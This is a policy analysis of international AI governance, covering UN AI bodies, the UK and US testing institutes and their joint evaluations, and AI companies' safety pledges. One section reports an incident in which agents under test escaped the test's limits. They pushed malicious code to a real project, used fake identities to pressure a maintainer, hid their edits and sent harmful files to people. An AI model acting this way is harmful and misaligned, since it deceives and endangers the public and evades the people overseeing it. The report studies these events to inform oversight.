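The United States went from sponsoring AI initiatives at the United Nations to opposing them in less than two years. In March 2024 it led the General Assembly's first broad resolution on AI, which supported "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems for sustainable development and excluded military uses. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, with more than 120 co-sponsors. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Neither resolution is binding because the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on such matters.

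That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad UN text on digital technology that included plans for a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The Assembly set up both in August 2025, again without a vote. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly summary of the evidence without recommending policies. The panel excludes military AI but otherwise covers a much wider range of subjects than the scientific report begun at Bletchley.

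By then American policy had changed. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, announced the panel's formation in New Delhi on the same day that Kratsios spoke there (TheNigeriaLawyer). But the American government opposed the panel's creation and can easily dismiss its findings. The panel also cannot compel any company to give it data, so it will depend on published research and whatever developers choose to share.

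The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Governments and others use the Dialogue to exchange views, but it cannot make rules. Rösti spoke there for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 states that Switzerland chaired that year. He said that AI should be firmly rooted in human rights and that governments must recognise the threats of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. These harms are serious but differ from the severe risks that the ministers had listed in Seoul.

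### The Security Council and autonomous weapons

On 23 September 2026, AI industry leaders briefed ambassadors on the risks of AI at the Security Council, the one UN body that can impose binding duties on all member states. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable models (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). An Anthropic co-founder had addressed the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, but the 2026 briefing was more unusual because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced earlier that September that they were slowing down their work.

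A briefing creates no obligations. The Security Council would need nine of its fifteen votes to act, with no veto from any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China. A binding resolution on frontier models has little chance of passing as long as the United States rejects global governance of AI. The meeting may have influenced opinion somewhat, since it came the day before Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House, but the two governments chose to deal with AI incidents directly rather than through the UN.

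Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, have moved a little further. They take place in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons, whose members told a group of government experts in 2023 to work out possible elements of an agreement. In November 2026 governments decided to start drafting rules. The expert group works by consensus, so one country can hold up a text. Its 2023 mandate left open whether an agreement would be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Council of Europe's treaty covers military AI. The drafting could fill part of that gap, though it concerns the use of weapons and not the general-purpose models that might go into them.

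### Do more forums dilute safety work?

A common complaint is that so many overlapping forums weaken the work on severe risks. Few governments have more than a handful of officials who understand frontier models, and every meeting takes up their time. A wider membership also tends to produce vaguer texts, and a government can endorse the least demanding one and point to it as proof of cooperation. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that they could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies. The signatories of the Paris statement promised to align their efforts and avoid duplication, but a year later in New Delhi, governments took note of several new platforms.

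The summit texts paid less attention to severe risks as the number of countries rose, but the larger membership may not be the cause. France renamed its summit before it had a long list of signatories to satisfy. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, turned against safety as a theme for its own reasons, and India wanted a summit about development. A small meeting with the same hosts and the same American government would probably not have agreed on risk thresholds either.

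Overlap between the summits and the UN matters less than the loss of a forum dedicated to severe risks. If the Seoul ministers had continued to work on thresholds while the UN discussed access and human rights, the two efforts could have coexisted, with some wasted time for officials. Instead the summits, which had been the main place for ministers to discuss severe risks, became another general forum. Work on those risks continued mostly among scientists, testing institutes and companies, who can define a threshold but cannot oblige a government to act on it.

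Defenders of the larger forums reply that Bletchley left out most of the world. Three African countries endorsed its declaration, compared with twelve for New Delhi's. This matters for safety as well as fairness. A cyberattack or an engineered pathogen could start in a country that has no frontier developer, and a company facing strict rules in 28 countries could look for data centres elsewhere. Governments are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Brookings observed that many of them worry at least as much about being shut out of AI as about its dangers. They have little reason to discuss limits with countries that offer them nothing in return.

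So far, though, the newcomers have joined discussions about access and development far more than those about severe risks. The New Delhi Declaration contains no position on catastrophic harm, so the 63 countries that endorsed it without having been at Bletchley did not endorse one. The argument that these countries could contribute to safety will be stronger once some of them have done so, perhaps through the UN panel, whose experts come from every region.

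For the most severe risks, the countries that matter most are those with the leading developers, above all the United States and China. Both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which require almost nothing of them. China took no part in the more specific texts, namely the 2023 testing statement, the Seoul thresholds and the Hiroshima code, and the United States voted against the UN panel that China supported. Adding countries to a forum does not get these two to agree on more, and neither does closing existing forums.

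## Government AI testing institutes and the agreements between them

Government institutes that test advanced AI models now do much of the work on severe risks that governments promised at Bletchley. The most important are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American CAISI. Both test leading developers' models before release, and the two governments agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would work together. Neither institute can require developers to take part. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and Britain could do little but wait for the White House to withdraw the request.

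### How an institute tests a model

According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI's agreements with developers let government testers examine a model before and after its release, and developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none. A typical safeguard is a filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack. Testers want it off because attackers may find a way around it, and because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses every dangerous request.

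The simplest tests are sets of questions, for instance on laboratory methods that could help someone make a pathogen. Others give the model tools and a goal and let it act as an agent over many steps. In a "cyber range", a simulated computer network, an agent might have to find a protected piece of data. Testers repeat such tasks because a model can fail once and succeed on the next try. They also attack the model's safeguards to see how much effort it takes to get a forbidden answer.

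An institute can test a released model without anyone's permission, and if the developer has published the weights, the institute can remove the safeguards itself. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in this way in 2025. But the public already has access to a model by the time it can be tested this way. If the weights are secret, outside testers also have to work through the same filters as other users.

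The institutes usually share test results with the developer first, so that it can fix flaws before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The institutes may then share the results with other parts of government. CAISI can test in classified settings and bring in specialists from across the government through the TRAINS Taskforce. The institutes tell the public the least, partly because a precise account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers.

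AISI has no legal power to demand a model from a developer, and would need an act of Parliament to get that power. CAISI is in much the same position. Even the reports that Biden made compulsory covered only developers' own tests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with American car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. That agency can buy a car like any other customer, but an unreleased model exists only on computers that its developer controls.

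Developers still have reasons to agree to testing. They get expert testing, including from officials with classified knowledge of weapons, and they may hope that cooperation will help them avoid compulsory rules. These reasons are weakest for a company that expects bad results or is in a hurry to release a model.

### The memorandum of April 2024 and the o1 test

Britain and the United States both announced institutes around the Bletchley summit, and on 1 April 2024 they signed a memorandum of understanding on cooperation between them. The British government summarized it in *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). In a statement to the UK Parliament, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the memorandum would help the institutes follow through on commitments made at Bletchley. The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test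 on a publicly accessible model, do research together, and explore staff exchanges. They also planned to share information within the limits of national law and their contracts. The contractual limit matters because an institute that has promised a developer confidentiality cannot simply pass its findings to an ally.

The institutes soon did more than the memorandum required by jointly testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before either was public. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a full report on it that month. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives a shorter account.

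The American and British institutes each ran their own tests of o1 on cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development, and compared the results with those of older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best older model. It solved three cryptography challenges that none of the older models could. In another test, models had to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning system. On a scale where 100% was the best improvement people had achieved, o1 averaged 48% and the best older model 49%. The British testers used their own cyber challenges, some of them unpublished, which reduces the chance that a model has already seen the answers in training.

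The gap on the American cyber test was only four challenges out of 40, which is weak evidence that o1 was generally better at hacking. The testers had limited time and gave no verdict on whether OpenAI should release the model. The scores matter little now that far stronger models exist. But it was new for two governments to test the same unreleased commercial model and then publish their findings, and this was roughly what Sunak had asked for before Bletchley.

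### The network and its joint exercises

In May 2024, leaders in Seoul signed a statement of intent on safety science, which led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States chaired the network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. Germany and Italy backed the Seoul statement but are not listed as separate members, while Kenya is a member but did not sign the statement.

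The network's main practical work has been a series of joint tests, intended mainly to find out whether laboratories in different countries would measure the same thing, rather than to rank models. In a pilot before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They found that small choices, such as how testers word a prompt, what settings they use and how they mark the answers, could change a model's score on the same questions.

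In a second exercise, led by Singapore, members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The testers used AI models to grade the answers and found that people had to check the grades, since an automated grader can miss a reply that opens with a refusal and then helps anyway. Translation can also make a test easier or harder. A low score in Telugu might reflect a weak safeguard, a poor translation or a poor grader, so someone who reads Telugu has to work out the cause.

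A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which are even harder to compare. An agent may take dozens of steps, and a different time limit or set of tools can change the outcome. Testers have to review the agent's steps as well as check whether it finished the task, since it might fail to commit fraud only because it could not operate a web browser.

An international limit on dangerous capabilities would depend on solving these problems. Suppose that governments had set the thresholds they planned in Seoul, and that a model counted as dangerous if it solved half of some set of tasks. A developer whose model scored 55% in London and 45% in Tokyo would prefer Tokyo's result. Governments would need to agree on the testing procedure before they could hold developers to the threshold.

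After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network set out points of agreement and disagreement in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members met again in Seoul and produced a document on best practice, which AISI introduced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The document is only advisory, so each institute can still choose how it tests.

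### From "safety" to "security" and "innovation"

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after declining to sign the Paris statement. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Most of the institute's work on frontier models already concerned those risks, so the change mainly limited what it could take on in future.

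The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to evaluate rival countries' models as well as American ones, and to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments. That last task fits poorly with its membership of an international network, because some of those governments were also its research partners.

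The network also dropped "safety" from its name at its San Diego meeting, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that Britain's institute would coordinate it. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A more likely reason for the new wording is that the US government could accept it. The United States stayed in the network, although its government was by then rejecting international control of AI at the UN.

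By October 2026 the American body had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's preferred term for AI.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

An AISI test in July 2026 gave unusually clear evidence of a danger that officials could only predict in 2023, and also put members of the public at risk. The institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the testers had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. They had also disabled the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

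On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It had researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages, some of which contained harmful files. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

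AISI counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. Most of the actions also belonged to a single line of activity. The test therefore showed that the behaviour was possible, but the shares of runs affected, 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

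The testers had made this behaviour more likely. In some runs they had set up the task wrongly, so the agent's instructions implied that the task had no solution within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people online. In its technical report, quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI concedes that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour, but says the need for them was not obvious in advance, partly because of how the developers had trained the models. The faulty instructions are only part of the explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when the testers had set up the task correctly.

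A model that knowingly attacked a stranger would be more alarming than one that thought the whole internet was part of the simulation. AISI's early analysis was mixed. Agents at one point referred to submitting code to "real GitHub", but the institute could not be certain when they understood that they were acting in the real world, or to what extent they believed the scenario was fictional.

A set of exam questions would probably not have exposed any of this, because the agent needed a hard goal, many steps and real people it could contact. Few outsiders could have run the test, since AISI could switch off the filters only because it was a trusted partner of the developers. AISI also published an account of its own mistakes, which other testers can learn from. A company worried about its share price might not have done so.

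The same freedom made the test dangerous. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. General security monitoring detected it, because AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Until then, the software project's main protection was a suspicious maintainer who did not know that a government laboratory was involved. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider that judgement quickly enough.

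AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its work. Real attackers can use the whole internet, so a test that restricts an agent's access may underestimate what the agent could do for them.

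### What the two institutes do together in 2026

The 2024 memorandum is still the most detailed public basis for cooperation between the British and American institutes. In September 2025, the two governments reaffirmed the partnership in a wider technology agreement, which mentions best practice in measurement, understanding of the most advanced models, and staff exchanges. Washington suspended that agreement three months later over trade disputes unrelated to AI safety. The institutes' working relationship did not obviously depend on the agreement.

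The best-documented joint work since the change of president also dates from September 2025, when OpenAI reported that both institutes had tested its products for weaknesses. CAISI's testers had found two new flaws in an agent that could operate a web browser. An attacker could have combined them to take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British testers had concentrated on safeguards against biological misuse. Both institutes did this useful security work after dropping "safety" from their names.

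Much less is public about their joint work in 2026. CAISI itself had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them of unreleased models. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

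But the American centre had little money and no stable leadership. ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of Britain's AISI, which had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The American centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, but its testers would still need developers' consent unless Congress also gave it the power to demand models.

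The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The administration finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some technical work still comes out through partners. In October, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

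### Seventeen days without early access

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as also covering these models.

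An American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the models went to partners, and gave as another reason that "they're American companies". The security concern is reasonable for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. But it does not explain why British testers had to wait, given that the two institutes had tested o1 together before its release.

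The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. The request did not breach the 2024 memorandum as summarised, because the memorandum covers the institutes' joint work and does not promise Britain access to any company's model. AISI could not enforce its own arrangements with the companies either, since those were voluntary.

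The American centre's chain of command was also awkward. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, Lutnick had in the spring invited two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Kratsios, to help run the centre. Cairncross's office later made the request about British access, and Kratsios had told the New Delhi summit that America rejected global governance of AI. Three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Kratsios.

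Two days after the news of the reversal, Britain and Canada announced a renewed partnership between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the partnership will cover information on frontier risks, coordinated evaluations and possibly staff exchanges. The arrangement may be useful, but Canada cannot give Britain early access to American models.

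### Has the cooperation kept its purpose?

Optimists can point out that the institutes have survived political change. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order but kept the testing and extended it to more companies, and the United States is still a member of the network. Some of the cooperation needs little political approval. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and testers in several countries, including the United States, use it. They could keep using it during a dispute between their governments. Technical staff also share an interest in accurate measurement, and few voters have strong views on technical questions such as how to grade a test in Kiswahili.

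The best evidence for the pessimists is that CAISI, the American centre, has stayed silent. In 2023, government testing was meant to be something people outside the companies could rely on. If CAISI finds a serious danger and tells only the developer and the White House, the model may become safer, but other governments learn nothing and the public cannot judge whether anyone acted. Some supporters of the move towards the White House hope it will bring the centre more influence and money. It may, and the centre needs more than $10 million a year, which is very little for the job. But the officials now supervising the testers also want American AI to sell abroad, which gives outsiders a reason to doubt any reassuring result.

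Both sides are partly right. The September dispute suggests that the institutes' cooperation has survived best where little depends on it. They kept working together on methods through every change of name, but access to the newest models, which made the British institute more than a research laboratory, stopped as soon as the White House asked.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private testers and do more research on questions such as how to verify what AI agents have done. They see these as questions on which a country other than the two AI superpowers could act as an honest broker. Both proposals are sensible, but private testers would also need developers' consent, and Britain's neutrality is easy to overstate while AISI depends on American companies for the models it most wants to test. Parliament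 could give AISI a legal claim to access by requiring developers to submit models before selling them in Britain. Developers could respond by releasing their models later in Britain than elsewhere, and the US government would very likely object.

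## Safety pledges by AI companies

Government testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, so testing before release depends largely on what developers have promised. AI companies have made three main sets of safety pledges to governments: to the Biden White House in July 2023, to Britain and South Korea at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and to President Trump in September 2026. Studies of the first two sets found large differences between companies and many promises too vague to check. The 2026 accord is more specific about oversight within companies, but press accounts of it mention no promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous.

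### Why governments asked for pledges

Governments can get a pledge much faster than a law because a pledge needs no legislative vote or agency rule. Biden and Harris met the heads of four AI companies in May 2023, and by 21 July seven companies had made voluntary commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges an "important bridge to government action." Officials were then working on the executive order that Biden signed that October.

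Pledges can also cover companies in several countries more easily than laws can. At Seoul, companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the same text, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Britain and South Korea secured a promise to set thresholds for severe risks from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, but the Chinese government did not join the ministers' statement on the same subject the next day.

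A company can sign a safety pledge and then do little to fulfil it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that voluntary measures carry no penalties and often include no way to monitor compliance. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

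### What the companies promised

*Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (Digital Watch, 2023) reproduces the July 2023 text, which contains eight commitments on subjects including red-teaming and watermarks for AI-generated images. The commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful than any then on the market, so GPT-4 and its rivals were exempt. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than each company's own best model. Under the original threshold, these commitments would hardly have applied to a company behind the frontier.

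The Seoul text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats most of these promises and adds a more demanding one. Each company would publish a safety framework stating the thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards, so it could set the thresholds high enough that it would never have to hold back a model.

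The accord of 29 September 2026 is mainly about how companies should manage AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways", a response to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

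| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; later Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI and Apple | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu; later 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
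| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for biological, cyber, self-replication and societal risks, among others | Risk assessment before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Monitoring during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Risk thresholds | None | Each company sets its own | None reported |
| If risks are too high | No specific promise | Company does not develop or deploy the model | Company fixes the problems it identifies |
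| Outside audit | Independent experts help with red-teaming | Company considers outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| Board oversight | None | None specified; company assigns roles and responsibilities | Independent board committee |
| Public reporting | Report on each significant new model | Safety framework, with reasons for later changes | None reported |
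| Deadline | Immediate effect | Framework due by the Paris summit, February 2025 | None reported |
| Who checks | Nobody named | Nobody named; company explains what part outsiders play, if any | The company's auditor and board |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI made all three sets of pledges, although Nvidia joined the Seoul commitments only after the summit. Amazon and Microsoft made the first two but did not sign the accord. No reported clause of the accord cancels the Seoul commitments, so the accord's six signatories are all still on record as promising to stop if the risks become intolerable.

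### How far companies kept the 2023 pledges

Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the July announcement that the pledges called for some outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. Two years later, Wang and colleagues carried out a partial audit. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two team members independently scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

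The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had joined only in July 2024. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, which matter because anyone who copies them has the whole model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none scored above two-thirds. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The higher figure cannot be right, because the average would be about 21% even if the other five companies had all scored two-thirds.

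Companies did better on promises that took little effort to keep or helped sell the product. All 16 reported what their models could do, and all 16 got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the institute. Watermarking had the highest average score, 92%, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark.

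These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reports, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a low score on protecting weights means little for them. But the scoring was sometimes generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

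The study also cannot show that the pledges changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories did better because the commitments already suited the way they worked.

### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul pledge was easier to check because it required companies to publish a framework by a fixed date, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives as 10 February 2025. Nine days later the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the pledge (press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025). A company could fall short by publishing an incomplete framework or none at all.

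Some companies still had no framework long after the deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted only twelve frameworks in December 2025. At least four of the 16 original signatories therefore had none that the study counted, and other companies had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a Samsung framework for on-device AI, but a model that runs on a phone is far smaller than the frontier models the pledge was about.

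Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are much stricter than the Seoul text, so the scores do not measure how much of its Seoul pledge each company kept. They also reflect what companies wrote, not what they did. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the strictness of the criteria does not fully explain the low scores.

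Companies were particularly weak on risk thresholds. Under the Seoul text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still urged OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and to notify the authorities when a model crosses one.

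Several companies also judged their risks relative to those of competitors, although the Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose rivals behave worse. Such comparisons can lower standards throughout the industry. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can argue that its similar model adds little danger, and a third can cite both.

Some companies later weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation, according to Stelling and colleagues. The Seoul text allows a company to change its approach but requires it to publish its reasons, so weakening a framework without explanation is one of the few actions that plainly contradict the text. This is hard to prove, however, because without a log of changes outsiders have to compare versions line by line and guess why the wording changed.

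Chinese companies have made similar promises outside the summits. A Carnegie article listed in METR's index describes how a Chinese set of AI safety commitments, involving DeepSeek and other companies, mirrors the Seoul text. The similar wording suggests that Chinese and American developers could discuss thresholds in the same terms, but it is not evidence that either group keeps its commitments. All six signatories of the 2026 accord are American, so it does not cover the Chinese models that Bessent called dangerous.

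### Do pledges lead to law or replace it?

Supporters of pledges have often defended them as preparation for law. The July 2023 text describes the pledges as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to follow them until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* expressed hope that the pledges would "set the stage" for binding measures. After Seoul, Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

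The case for voluntary pledges is that companies can test new practices before lawmakers write them into law, and that once several companies have adopted a practice, others can hardly claim it is impossible. Some evidence supports this. Biden's executive order required developers to report red-team results three months after the first companies had promised red-teaming, and laws in the EU and California now refer to safety frameworks of the kind that companies promised at Seoul. The pledges gave lawmakers more working examples to draw on.

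Critics object that a pledge can make a law seem unnecessary. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. A government that doesn't want to regulate can cite the pledge as its reason. In July 2023 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, said that voluntary commitments "are not enough when it comes to Big Tech", according to Common Dreams. The Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the commitments but also wanted enforceable requirements.

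In 2023, compulsory reporting followed the July pledges within months, which counts against the strong version of this objection. But when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, nobody cancelled the pledges, so they outlasted the rule they were supposed to lead to. Whether pledges lead to binding rules seems to depend largely on whether the government that collects them wants such rules.

Pledges can also influence what a later law contains. At a G7 meeting in 2026, AI executives offered governments a role in a shared process for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and somebody can enforce them. Otherwise, governments might pass a law based on whatever the companies were already willing to do.

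### The accord of September 2026

Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and called it "a form of protection", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, and that the text mentions no consequences for breaking the agreement.

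Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses half of its agents' attempts to break into other systems. Under the accord, the auditor reports this to the board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes the problem. That would be an improvement at a company where such findings never reach the board. But no reported clause requires the company to tell the government or the public, or to stop using the agents in the meantime. The directors decide how urgent the problem is, and they also have a duty to shareholders.

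The four layers address a weakness in current practice. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on involving internal auditors in risk decisions, and only Anthropic documented anything like a senior executive responsible for risk. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent committee that received such warnings directly might have acted on them.

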